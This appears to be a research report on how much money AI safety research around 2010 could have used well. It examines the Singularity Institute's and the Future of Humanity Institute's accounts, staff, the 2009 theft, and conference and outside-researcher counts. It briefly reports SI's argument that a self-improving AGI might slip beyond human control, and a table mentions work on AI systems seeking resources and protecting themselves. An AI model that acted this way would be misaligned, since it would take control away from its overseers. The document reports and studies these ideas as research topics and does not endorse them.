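# Absorptive capacity of AI safety research around 2010

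## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Around 2010, at most a few dozen people were researching how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from harming humanity, with about a million dollars a year between them. Most worked at the Singularity Institute (SI) or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). SI was a nonprofit in California, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013. FHI was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. A field's absorptive capacity is the most money it can turn, in a given period, into work worth what it costs.

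Some people now think that AI safety research should have had far more money around 2010. According to *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, a later retrospective, funding was a major bottleneck between 2000 and 2010, and a donor who looked would quickly have found several organizations able to use more. But the charity evaluator GiveWell examined the Singularity Institute (SI) in 2012 and declined to recommend it. The retrospective relies on published timelines and its writer's own impressions, so it is weak evidence about whether the field could have used much more money.

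Donors face a similar question in 2026. The AI company Anthropic has gone public, and its founders' pledges to charity are worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warned in the article that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

### AI and its risks between 2008 and 2012

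AI programs around 2010 were built for single tasks. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone that October. The best programs for the board game Go could beat a professional only with a handicap of several stones. Few AI researchers worked on neural networks, the basis of today's language models, until autumn 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. No program could hold an open-ended conversation or write useful software from a description in English. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work that people can do, did not appear close, so anyone who wanted to study its dangers had nothing to run experiments on.

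SI reasoned about such machines anyway. It used the name Friendly AI both for an AGI whose goals are compatible with human welfare and for the research meant to make one possible. SI argued that an AGI able to rewrite its own program might improve itself until people could no longer control it, and that it would pursue whatever goals its designers had given it, even badly stated ones. So the designers had to work out beforehand how to express human values in a form a machine can act on, and how to make a machine keep its goals while it changes its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded SI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, set out a first approach in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the machine's goal should be to do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

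Until 2006, SI's mission in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence," according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2001 it began developing a programming language to help build it, but cancelled the project in 2003. By 2010 its mission was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and to foster a community of researchers. A donor in 2010 would therefore have funded theory and recruitment, with no product whose progress could show whether the money was being used effectively.

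Machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically, was a separate and more respectable field. Its philosophers and computer scientists mostly studied existing or near-term systems, asking, for example, whether a care-home robot should report a patient who refuses medicine, or how a military drone could apply the laws of war. Such machines have limited powers, and people can correct them when they err, whereas Friendly AI research started from a machine that might not allow correction. Machine ethicists were among the academics closest to Friendly AI research whom SI or FHI could hope to recruit, but they would have had to switch to a different problem.

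Few AI researchers worked on catastrophic risk. AGI seemed very far off, and earlier researchers had damaged the field's credibility by promising it too soon. There were hardly any grants or jobs for work on the topic, so taking it up hurt a young researcher's career. The topic gained a little recognition in December 2009, when the third edition of the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, became the first edition to mention Friendly AI.

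Outsiders then took the experts' silence as evidence against the danger. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls thinking as a journalist, as late as 2015, that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Matthews now calls this a mistake, because most computer scientists had not foreseen the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) either.

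### Where the term comes from

Economists first applied the idea to foreign aid. According to *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* (Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2007), the World Bank acknowledged in its 1949 annual report that there were limits to what poor countries could absorb. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists used the concept to calculate how much capital developing countries needed, which helped to raise money. By the 2000s, when governments were debating whether to double aid, people used it to warn against waste. *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity* lists four things people mean by the term: promised money is held up before it is paid out; large inflows push up the currency and hurt exporters; each further dollar does less good than the one before; and aid weakens the institutions that handle it. The third, diminishing returns, is closest to what matters for a research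 field, though a grant that goes unspent because there is no one to hire is similar to the first.

Some definitions of absorptive capacity use a cut-off. UIA's *Limited country capacity to absorb foreign aid* defines capacity as the amount a country can invest at a return above a socially acceptable rate. To apply the same idea to research, let V(m) be the dollar value of the work a field does in a year on a budget of m dollars. If returns diminish, absorptive capacity is the budget at which one more dollar buys one dollar's worth of work, or V′(m) = 1. Because the test applies to the last dollar, a group may do excellent work with its first $500,000 and have no good use for the next.

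The hard part is valuing the work, because the answer depends heavily on which effects one counts. *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety* credits the early grants mainly with bringing people into the field and with giving Bostrom the academic platform from which his book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wide public. It finds that SI's early papers, apart from those on decision theory, had little influence on later technical work. On that view, a donor who judged FHI by its research plans for the next year or two would have missed most of what the grants achieved. But this judgment is made in hindsight, and a donor in 2010 could only have guessed at it.

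The term has a different meaning in the study of firms. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. Here a firm absorbs knowledge rather than money, and its ability to do so depends mostly on what its staff already know. Two of the paper's conclusions also apply to absorbing money. First, a firm cannot gain the capacity simply by hiring, because new staff take a long time to learn how the firm works and what it needs. Second, a firm that neglects a fast-moving subject early on may end up in "lockout", where it lacks the expertise to notice that the subject has become important and catching up costs more each year. A funder with no AI expertise in 2010 was in much the same position.

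The closest comparison comes from research funding. Between 1998 and 2003, the United States government raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66 percent rise after inflation in research costs. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen reviewed the results in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. American biomedical publications kept growing, but no faster than before. When the budget then shrank in real terms, young scientists who had trained during the boom competed for too few posts.

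Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with adjustment costs, the costs of expansion itself. These more than double when the speed of expansion doubles, and economists often model them as quadratic. Suppose that adding n people in a year causes n² units of disruption. Adding eight people in one year then causes 64 units, while adding two a year for four years causes 16. A grant of $1 million a year, which this report counts as large, would have roughly tripled SI's spending at once. But SI would have had to find perhaps a dozen people, whereas the NIH had to find thousands.

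### Room for more funding, importance and spending

GiveWell uses its own term, "room for more funding," for how much more money one organization could use well, given its plans and its other donors. In December 2009, GiveWell's *An essential question that no one is asking charities* gave the example of Smile Train, a charity that pays for cleft surgery. Smile Train appeared to have "more money than doctors," and over half of its funds went to activities far removed from the surgery it advertised. From about that time, GiveWell asked promising charities for a scenario analysis, which described what they would do with each of several levels of unrestricted funds (money a charity may spend as it judges best). GiveWell could later compare the analysis with what the charity had done.

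By 2015 GiveWell no longer gave a single figure for how much more money a charity could use. Its *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) sorts the money that would pay for more of a charity's existing work into levels, based on how likely the charity is to need it. A charity that receives less than Level 1 will more likely than not have its work held back by a lack of money in the coming year. The chance of avoiding this is about 80 percent with Level 2 funding and about 95 percent with Level 3.

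An organization's room for more funding can differ from the field's absorptive capacity. If a donor has already promised to pay for everything SI plans, SI has no room for more funding, even if the field could use more. SI might also have had no good plan for another million dollars while a university department did.

The importance of a cause does not determine how much money it can use. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, the need in Japan was obvious, but GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding because the Japanese government could pay for all of it. In Haiti the year before, the need was desperate and the main obstacles were logistical. Importance enters the definition of absorptive capacity through V. If the work matters twice as much, each dollar's worth of it counts double, and it makes sense to spend further down the curve. But if the next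 dollar produces no work, doubling the importance of the work changes nothing. Someone could therefore consistently believe that AI threatened everyone's life and that SI had no use for another million dollars that year.

Almost any organization can spend money, but that is a much weaker achievement than using it well. *Aid Project Proliferation and Absorptive Capacity* models aid projects as producing both development and "throughput," the private rewards of handling money, such as kickbacks or the career credit an official gets for disbursing it. A research institute can likewise spend money on conferences, websites and new staff, which look like growth whether or not they lead to any research.

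### Capacity now and capacity later

How much money a field can use in a given year depends partly on what donors funded in earlier years. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, shows how much that amount can change. It received an unusually large sum in 2011 and then struggled to sign agreements for distributions big enough to use it, so GiveWell stopped recommending it at the end of 2013. A donor who asked that year how much more the foundation could use would have been told close to zero. The foundation committed most of the money in 2014, and by November 2015 GiveWell put its funding gap at $98.2 million. That figure was partly a bet, since the foundation had again failed to reach new agreements in 2015. The comparison with research is also limited, because it is easier to increase the supply of nets than of researchers.

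GiveWell calls funding "capacity-relevant" when it helps an organization grow or learn, and "execution" funding when it only buys more of the same work. Its example is GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. Early grants took GiveDirectly from a few hundred thousand dollars a year to more than $10 million, and GiveWell thinks that without them it might have stayed small, with much less room for funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, describes a similar effect in its own work. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* attributes the growing supply of good funding opportunities partly to a decade of hiring staff and exploring new causes.

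Development economists have made this argument for longer. Jeffrey Sachs holds that low absorptive capacity is the reason a country needs aid. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney point to Botswana, where aid fell from 18.8 percent of national income in the 1980s to 1.9 percent in 1990–2003 as the country grew. They add that not all the countries that escaped poverty this way had started from the worst position, particularly in education, which suggests that money builds capacity more easily where there are already trained people.

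Even if SI could not have spent $5 million well in 2010, the same amount spread over the years to 2015 could still have produced an AI safety field able to use much more. That second claim needs separate evidence, because a small organization can also spend money without lasting effect.

### What might have been in short supply

A field is funding-constrained if a lack of money is the main thing holding it back, and talent-constrained if a lack of suitable people is. These two categories are too coarse for a field as small as AI safety research was around 2010, because a new institute also needs someone to supervise newcomers, someone to run the office, and problems definite enough for its researchers to work on. Each of these shortages would leave different evidence.

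| In short supply | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Posts with money behind them stay empty, although the institute advertises widely and pays a normal salary |
| Supervisors | Able newcomers arrive but finish little, or senior people's own output drops as they train them |
| Managers | Projects stall halfway, accounts come late, and nobody can say what a past grant achieved |
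| Well-posed problems | Capable people with time and a salary restate the worry or drift to other topics, and papers do not build on one another |
| Academic standing | Suitable people say in private that they are interested but decline posts, and universities and journals turn the subject away |
| Money | Willing people and finished plans wait for salaries, and a new grant turns into the planned work within months |

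Money removes some of these shortages faster than others. An institute can hire an accountant on the ordinary labour market, but not an experienced supervisor of Friendly AI research if only a handful of people have ever done any. It could try to recruit academics from nearby fields, but this is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science*, which uses NIH data, finds that it takes substantial funding to get a scientist to work on even marginally different topics, though the benefits of better research may outweigh the cost. Those scientists were moving between respectable subjects, whereas a computer scientist who turned to AGI risk in 2010 would also have lost some standing.

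Several of the signs are ambiguous. Cash in the bank may mean that an institute cannot find anyone to hire, or that it is keeping a reserve because its donors are unreliable. A lack of applicants is even harder to interpret, because hardly anyone trains for a job that does not exist. A field without money will therefore look short of people even if creating jobs would attract them.

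## Accounts and staff of the two institutes

American charities file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, so an outsider can reconstruct most of SI's finances. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) does this for 2002 to 2009. Reinhart had no connection with SI and was deciding whether to give it money. The returns contained two bookkeeping errors, one of $4.86 and one of $70,179, and Reinhart concluded that neither hid missing money. Reinhart decided to donate, which is a reason to discount the praise in the analysis, but not the figures. FHI was part of Oxford University and filed no return of its own, so its finances are harder to reconstruct.

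### SI's income, spending and reserves

The figures for 2010 onwards come from the news organization ProPublica, whose page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* republishes data from the tax returns. ProPublica has no extracted figures for 2008 or 2009. The 2009 income figure is the total of gross receipts that Amy Willey, SI's chief operating officer, emailed to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, after an interview in February 2011. The 2009 figure for net assets (what SI would have had left after paying its debts) is the 2010 total minus the 2010 surplus.

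| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | – | Deficit | – |
| 2009 | $631,794 | – | Surplus before the theft | About $170,000 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | +$270,229 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | −$9,388 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | +$319,847 | $752,290 |

Reinhart found a surplus in every year except 2008, when SI apparently spent money left over from 2007. SI had one more surplus, in 2010, before a small deficit in 2011. It had a surplus again in 2012, but would have ended that year about $12,000 short without $332,324 from asset sales. This was probably payment for the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference that SI sold in December 2012.

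SI never had a full year's spending in reserve. Its net assets would have covered about eight months at the 2010 rate of spending, five months at the 2011 rate and seven at the 2012 rate. Reinhart thought it should save up a year's worth, partly to survive the loss of a donor and partly to be able to hire a good researcher if one turned up.

SI kept about 30 cents of every dollar it received in 2010. This surplus is the closest thing in these accounts to evidence that SI had money it could not use, but there are more ordinary explanations. SI's reserves were very low after the theft, and its staff told Karnofsky that they liked to keep a little spare money for conferences and for people they might want to hire. Some of the money may also have come too late to spend that year. According to Timelines, two donors, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, offered on December 21, 2010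 to match up to $125,000 in donations over the following month. SI's tax return would have looked the same if it had run out of ideas, so the surplus doesn't show what SI would have done with more money.

In 2011 SI's donations fell from $756,002 to $664,211, yet it spent 48 percent more than the year before. In 2012 donations passed $1 million and spending rose another 37 percent. SI therefore doubled its spending in two years without accumulating much cash, and it clearly had no difficulty spending money. It is less clear how much of the increase went to research. In 2013, when SI no longer ran the Summit and had narrowed its work to mathematical research, its spending fell back to $702,093.

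### Donors and the theft of 2009

A few people supplied most of SI's income. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000: $125,000 came from Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. This surprised Reinhart, who had expected many small gifts. By early 2011 the donor base had widened somewhat, but SI staff told Karnofsky that Thiel alone had given $250,000 over the past year. That is about a third of the donations on the 2010 tax return. Donations have remained concentrated since then. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 donors since 2000, of whom ten have given at least $500,000 each, including Thiel's foundation, Tallinn and Evans.

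Dependence on one person's yearly decision makes it hard to hire. A researcher who gives up a university post will want some assurance of still having a salary in three years, but at the end of 2010 SI had only enough money for eight months, plus whatever Thiel chose to give next. A promise of several years' support might therefore have helped SI more than the same yearly sum decided one year at a time. This is an inference from how people choose jobs, and the accounts do not record whether anyone turned SI down for this reason.

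In November 2009 SI discovered that it had lost $118,803 to theft. The sum was nearly a fifth of the year's gross receipts and more than SI paid anyone in a year. Without the theft, SI would have ended 2009 with about $290,000 instead of $170,000. SI attributed the loss to "a contractor" in its tax return but later wrote that two former employees had stolen the money. A local police log from that December lists a loss of only $51,000, so either SI did not yet know the full amount or the log concerned only one of the two. By July 2012, according to Timelines, SI had won court judgments requiring both to repay everything and had recovered several thousand dollars.

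Willey uncovered the theft about two months after arriving as an intern. SI made her its chief compliance officer in December 2009 and its chief operating officer in April 2010. According to a reply posted under Reinhart's analysis, new controls let board members view the bank accounts online, and the board reviewed transactions at monthly meetings. Three of the five board members were by then major recent donors, so people who had funded much of the work could check how the money was spent.

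GiveWell later counted the theft against SI, and it is evidence that SI was short of management, because a small organization ought to notice when someone takes a fifth of its income. But money could have relieved this shortage quickly, since Willey's salary was only about $50,000. A donor worried about waste in 2010 could have paid for an experienced administrator before funding anything else.

### SI's staff and what they worked on

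Karnofsky's interview notes are also the best record of who worked at SI around the start of 2011 and what they were paid. The figures are rough because Jasen Murray, who ran SI's program for visiting students, and some colleagues gave them from memory.

| Person | Role | Pay | Main work in February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow | $80,000 a year | Two books on rationality |
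| Michael Vassar | President | $60,000 a year | Planning a panel of experts to review research on subjects such as diet |
| Amy Willey | Chief operating officer | $50,000 a year | Administration and the Summit |
| Anna Salamon | Research fellow | $36,000 a year | Getting SI's ideas into academic publications |
| Carl Shulman | Researcher | Not given | The same |
| Peter de Blanc | Research fellow | $1,500 a month, room and board | A paper for a conference on AGI |
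| Steve Rayhawk | Researcher | $1,500 a month, room and board | A position paper and a demonstration for the same conference |
| Jasen Murray | Head of the Visiting Fellows program | $1,500 a month, room and board | Running the program |
| Visiting fellows | Mostly students | Room and board | Models of Friendliness, decision theory, the Fermi paradox |

The notes are inconsistent about the visiting fellows' pay. All of them are listed as receiving $1,500 a month in one place, but only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray are in another. SI also employed a media director, Michael Anissimov, who is missing from the notes.

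The four full-time salaries come to $226,000, and the Visiting Fellows program cost about $180,000 a year. SI staff put total spending at around $500,000, but the 2010 tax return lists $644,669. The Summit probably explains most of the gap. SI reported $158,891 in program service revenue that year, and in earlier years this revenue had come only from the Summit. Staff may have left out the conference's income and costs because they thought of it as paying for itself. Subtracting $158,891 from the spending on the return leaves about $486,000.

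SI started the Summit in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and charged no admission until 2008. The Summit cost $101,577 in 2007. By 2010 it was making a small profit, and Reinhart considered it a particular success because it brought SI publicity and contacts at no net cost. But it was a public event on technology in general, and it took up staff time. SI's other spending was about $670,000 in 2011 and $1.02 million in 2012, if the Summit still roughly broke even in those years.

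The Visiting Fellows program was closer to research. From 2009 it brought students to California for a few months to write papers and talks on AI and related subjects. Murray and the others told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations, presumably because some of the visitors or their friends became supporters. SI ended the program in March 2011 and planned to follow it with a "Rationality Bootcamp" from June to August. The bootcamp was part of SI's wider effort to teach people to reason better, along with LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, and his books.

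Yudkowsky, SI's best-paid researcher, was mostly writing about how to think. He had given a reason in April 2003, when, according to Timelines, he told supporters that SI needed "extremely bright programmers" and that a book on rationality might attract them. SI later described LessWrong as one of its main places for recruiting, and many of the visiting fellows first heard of SI there. The choice suggests that Yudkowsky, at least, thought people were scarcer than money, since a book would have been a very slow way to add staff if SI had known of several capable people who were only waiting for a salary.

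For a while SI also supported work on building AGI. In 2008 it gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel, who was then SI's director of research. Goertzel worked only on OpenCog at SI, and he stepped down in 2010 after SI lost interest in the project. A donor who wanted to fund safety work could therefore have wrongly assumed from a staff list that SI's director of research worked on safety.

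Reinhart reproduces SI's own list of its researchers' and fellows' output in 2009, which includes five papers and five talks, four of them given at the Summit. Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of the papers, on arms control and on machine ethics, and de Blanc wrote one on expected utility. This is modest output for an organization with receipts of over $600,000, but SI spent only part of its money on research. If the whole Visiting Fellows program, Salamon's salary and half of Yudkowsky's count as research, SI spent $256,000 on research in 2010, or 40 percent of its total spending. This figure leaves out Shulman's pay but includes all of the fellows' time, which is generous to SI.

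SI's donors apparently mostly let it decide how to use their gifts, so it could have moved more money into research without raising more. Its leaders evidently either thought publicity and training were more valuable then than another researcher, or knew of nobody suitable. Either way, a donor who wanted to fund research had good reason to ask whether SI would spend a new gift the same way as earlier ones.

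SI could also have spent more on the researchers it already had. Reinhart noted that Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer, and Salamon earned less than half of Yudkowsky's salary in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. Raising the salaries of Salamon, de Blanc and Rayhawk to $80,000 each would have cost $168,000 a year, less whatever SI saved on room and board. Their output might not have changed much at first, since they were already working there for less. But they might have stayed longer, and people with families or debts could have afforded to join them. The 2011 staff list includes only people who accepted SI's terms, so it doesn't show how many others would have joined for higher pay.

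### FHI's money and hiring

FHI also owed its existence to one donor. In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the first grant was enough for a few people for three years. When the institute closed, Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first appointments, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which puts Martin's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

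Sandberg gives totals for multi-year periods, not yearly budgets. Spread evenly over seven years, FHI's £1.3 million is about £186,000 a year, or a little under $300,000 at 2010 exchange rates. Adding SI's 2010 spending gives about $930,000 for the two institutes. A second grant from the Oxford Martin School brought FHI £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. Together these come to £475,000 a year, so FHI's income more than doubled around 2012.

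The figure of £186,000 is probably too low. Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 attributes 60 percent to the Martin school, 20 percent to the insurer Amlin and 20 percent to private donors. It omits the European Union, which paid for one of FHI's first large projects. Still, Amlin's money only began in 2013, so in the years around 2010 FHI must have depended on Martin even more than SI depended on Thiel. Unlike Thiel's money, Martin's came in grants lasting several years, so Bostrom could plan ahead.

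In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, all on temporary contracts with no teaching duties. Bostrom wanted people who could work on questions without an established method, but he could not simply choose them. Sandberg recalls that appointment panels included outside members of the faculty, and that new researchers had to produce work that other academics could understand. Hiring also took time. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), faculty staff interviewed Sandberg in July 2005, and he took up the post the following January.

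SI could hire anyone it liked, including Yudkowsky, who had left school as a teenager and taught himself, but it had little standing to attract established academics. FHI had Oxford's reputation but found it harder to hire people with unusual careers. A donor with $1 million in 2010 could therefore have reached more kinds of people by splitting it between the two institutes.

FHI's funding also came with conditions. Its first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI and a neighbouring ethics centre at Oxford studied the ethics of improving human mental abilities, for example with drugs. According to Sandberg, the researchers wanted to deliver what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions that interested them more. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books.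 Sandberg concedes that the staff may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy funders.

Sandberg calls these years funding-constrained. He quotes a LessWrong comment from FHI's side that without enough unrestricted funds, "we have to chase academic funding pots", which pulled researchers towards less relevant work. The topics of the grants support this account, which would be weak evidence alone because it is a former employee's recollection and nearly all academics remember having too little money. FHI could therefore have used more money without hiring anybody. If a private donor had replaced a grant for work on enhancement, the same researchers could have started on AI within months. The gain would have been limited to the time of three or four people, and it would have depended on whether they wanted to switch.

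In 2009 Bostrom began a book on the risks of human extinction, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. FHI's work on enhancement was ending by 2010, and Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI to about January 2011, when it held its first conference on the subject. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. According to Ough, the institute moved to larger rooms in about 2011.

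The appointments of Armstrong and Dewey are the best evidence in FHI's staff records that more money could produce more AI safety researchers at the time. FHI secured its second large grant in 2011 and both were at work by the end of 2012, so it did find suitable people under Oxford's rules. But two appointments in two years is slow growth, and the records do not show whether FHI stopped at two for lack of money or of candidates. Not all the new money went to AI safety, since the program it funded also supported Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known study of how many jobs computers might take over.

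### How many people worked on AI risk

Counting staff overstates the amount of research, because most people at both institutes also did other work. Full-time equivalents are a fairer measure, with two people who spend half their time on AI risk counting as one. Neither institute published such a figure for early 2011, so the estimates below depend on guesses about how people divided their time. They count only research on AI risk, not administration, fundraising, the Summit or rationality training.

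| Researchers in early 2011 | Low estimate | High estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI: Salamon, Shulman, de Blanc, Rayhawk | 2.0 | 4.0 | Half to all of their time |
| SI: Yudkowsky | 0.1 | 0.5 | Mostly writing about rationality |
| SI: visiting fellows | 1.0 | 2.0 | Four people, a quarter to half of their time |
| FHI: Bostrom | 0.5 | 0.9 | Working mainly on the AI part of the book |
| FHI: three other researchers | 0.3 | 0.75 | A tenth to a quarter of their time |
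| Total | 3.9 | 8.15 | |

The number of visiting fellows is the least certain assumption. The program cost $15,000 a month. If only de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray received the $1,500 allowance, $10,500 remained for room and board, enough for seven to ten people at $1,000 to $1,500 each. If everyone received the allowance, the money would have covered only five or six people. Both totals include de Blanc, Rayhawk and Murray, so there would have been between two and seven visitors. The visitors were students on short stays, and an hour of their time was probably worth less than an hour of Shulman's.

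Yudkowsky's range is also wide, because he may have been doing research that was never published. In a discussion under Reinhart's analysis about how well SI could protect its research, one comment mentions AI work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that was separate from SI's other activities and more secretive. Karnofsky's notes do not mention Herreshoff. If the two spent much of their time on unpublished research, the total for SI should be up to one person higher.

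The time FHI's researchers spent on AI risk grew quickly. Sandberg writes that the subject had worried FHI's members for years but was not yet a core part of their academic work before Bostrom began the book. If the four researchers of 2008 spent 5 to 15 percent of their time on it, their work amounted to 0.2 to 0.6 of a full-time post. By the end of 2012, when Armstrong and Dewey were there and Bostrom was well into the book, the total was probably between two and four full-time posts.

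The two institutes together thus had the equivalent of about four to eight full-time researchers on AI risk in early 2011. SI had roughly three to six and a half of these and spent about $486,000 a year, excluding the Summit, or between $75,000 and $157,000 per full-time researcher. At that average cost, a grant of $1 million a year would have paid for between six and thirteen more. This estimate doesn't account for whether those researchers existed, or whether the few people already at work could have trained them. To hire them, SI and FHI would have had to at least double their research staff in about a year and recruit most of the newcomers from universities.

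## Researchers outside the two institutes

A donor with $1 million in 2010 could have funded researchers outside SI and FHI. Universities employed thousands of AI researchers and philosophers, some of whom already wrote about the long-term future of AI. How much money they could have used well depends on how many would have accepted it and switched to working on catastrophic risk.

SI's 2012 bibliography of AI risk has 89 entries. This number is a poor guide to how many outsiders a donor could have paid, because one person can write many papers and SI's own people wrote some of these. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon et al.), for example, has six authors, five of them SI staff or visiting fellows. A call for papers gives a better count, because contributors have to write something new on a set topic by a deadline, which is close to what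 grant recipients have to do.

### A call for papers in 2012

FHI put out such a call for AGI-Impacts, a conference in Oxford on December 10 and 11, 2012. It invited papers on how to predict the effects of AGI, how to control it, and how to keep such research rigorous when nobody could run experiments. Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, ran the academic side of the conference with Bostrom. The call drew 39 submissions, according to *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller 2014). Reviewers accepted 11 of them without knowing who had written them.

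Nine papers from the conference, by 12 authors, appeared in a journal issue in 2014. Armstrong, Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were at FHI, and Kaj Sotala was at SI. The eight from outside the two institutes were Steve Omohundro, an independent computer scientist; Ben Goertzel, who had left SI by then, and his father Ted, a sociologist; Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville; Miles Brundage, a graduate student; András Kornai, a mathematical linguist; and the AGI researchers Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov.

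If the rejected papers had the same average number of authors and the same share of outsiders as the accepted ones, about 35 outsiders answered the call for papers without being paid to. That is several times the combined research staff of SI and FHI. The estimate is rough because some people may have submitted more than one paper and outsiders' papers may have been rejected more often. Writing one paper is also a much smaller commitment than changing fields.

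Müller was not sure that these people had anything solid to work on. AI at the time was too far from general intelligence for researchers to tell what form a dangerous system would take, and Müller saw "a serious question whether rigorous work is even possible at this point". The approaches in the volume mostly assume an agent with goals, which a superintelligent machine might not be. Because Müller was an organizer of the conference, these concerns are fairly strong evidence that well-posed problems were scarce. More money would not have fixed that directly, but it could have paid people to look for better problems.

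### The size of the AGI and Winter Intelligence meetings

AGI-Impacts shared its venue and most of its audience with that year's AGI conference, part of a series that began in 2008 for people trying to build general intelligence. AGI-08 accepted 49 papers. *Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, a preliminary call for papers for AGI-09, limited attendance to 150. Goertzel reports in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI-09 received 67 submissions. Sandberg describes AGI-Impacts as the successor to FHI's Winter Intelligence conference, held in January 2011.

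| Meeting | People | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2008 | – | 49 accepted |
| AGI conference, 2009 | At most 150 | 67 submitted, 33 accepted in full and 13 as position papers |
| Winter Intelligence, January 2011 | About 85 at the session on machine intelligence | Invited talks |
| AGI conference, 2011 | More than 200 registered | – |
| AGI conference, 2012 | About 150 | – |
| AGI-Impacts, December 2012 | Most of those at the 2012 AGI conference | 39 submitted, 11 accepted |

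The AGI conferences each brought together between 150 and 200 people, but most of them wanted to build AGI. After the 2011 meeting, Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat asked participants whether AGI would be a net positive for humankind. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that about 85 percent of the 60 who replied said yes. The survey allowed only "true" or "false", and many respondents complained about its design. Those who said yes may still have seen a point in safety research, since someone can expect a good outcome on balance and want to make a bad one less likely. But people who expect their work to benefit humanity have little reason to leave it for research on its dangers.

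FHI's 2011 conference drew a more mixed crowd. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 questionnaires for *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) on the day devoted to machine intelligence. The response rate was about 41 percent, which implies that about 85 people attended that day. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. If the people who did not reply were similar, about 40 technical researchers attended. Respondents said they had already thought about the subject a good deal, with an average answer close to "minor research focus". Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the group was small and self-selected, and those who replied were probably the keenest.

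The Future of Humanity Institute's published program for that day lists seven talks, and only two, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, have titles about controlling AI or making it safe. The other speakers included Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, on how machines learn the foundations of knowledge; Moshe Looks of Google, on the medium-term prospects of machine intelligence; and Demis Hassabis, then at University College London, on using neuroscience to build AGI. So FHI could get good technical people to come to Oxford and listen, but the talks on risk came from FHI itself and SI. The next day a smaller group met in a boardroom at the Ashmolean Museum to discuss roughly 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript, which they had to read beforehand.

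### AGI researchers and academics who wrote about risk

A few outsiders had already written about advanced AI in ways relevant to safety. The table's last column is a judgment based on their jobs and earlier work. None of them is on record as having asked for or turned down a grant on these terms.

| Person | Position around 2010 | Related work | Likely effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | Independent researcher in California | Why AI systems with very different goals would seek resources and protect themselves | More of Omohundro's own time on safety |
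| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind, an AI company | Mathematical definitions of intelligence | Very little |
| Marcus Hutter | Professor at the Australian National University | AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent | A student or postdoc studying the safety of such agents |
| Ben Goertzel | Head of Novamente, an AI company | How a self-improving AGI might keep its original goals | Mostly work on building AGI |
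| David Chalmers | Philosopher in Canberra and New York | A long philosophical analysis of the intelligence explosion | Workshops, a postdoc, some of Chalmers's time |
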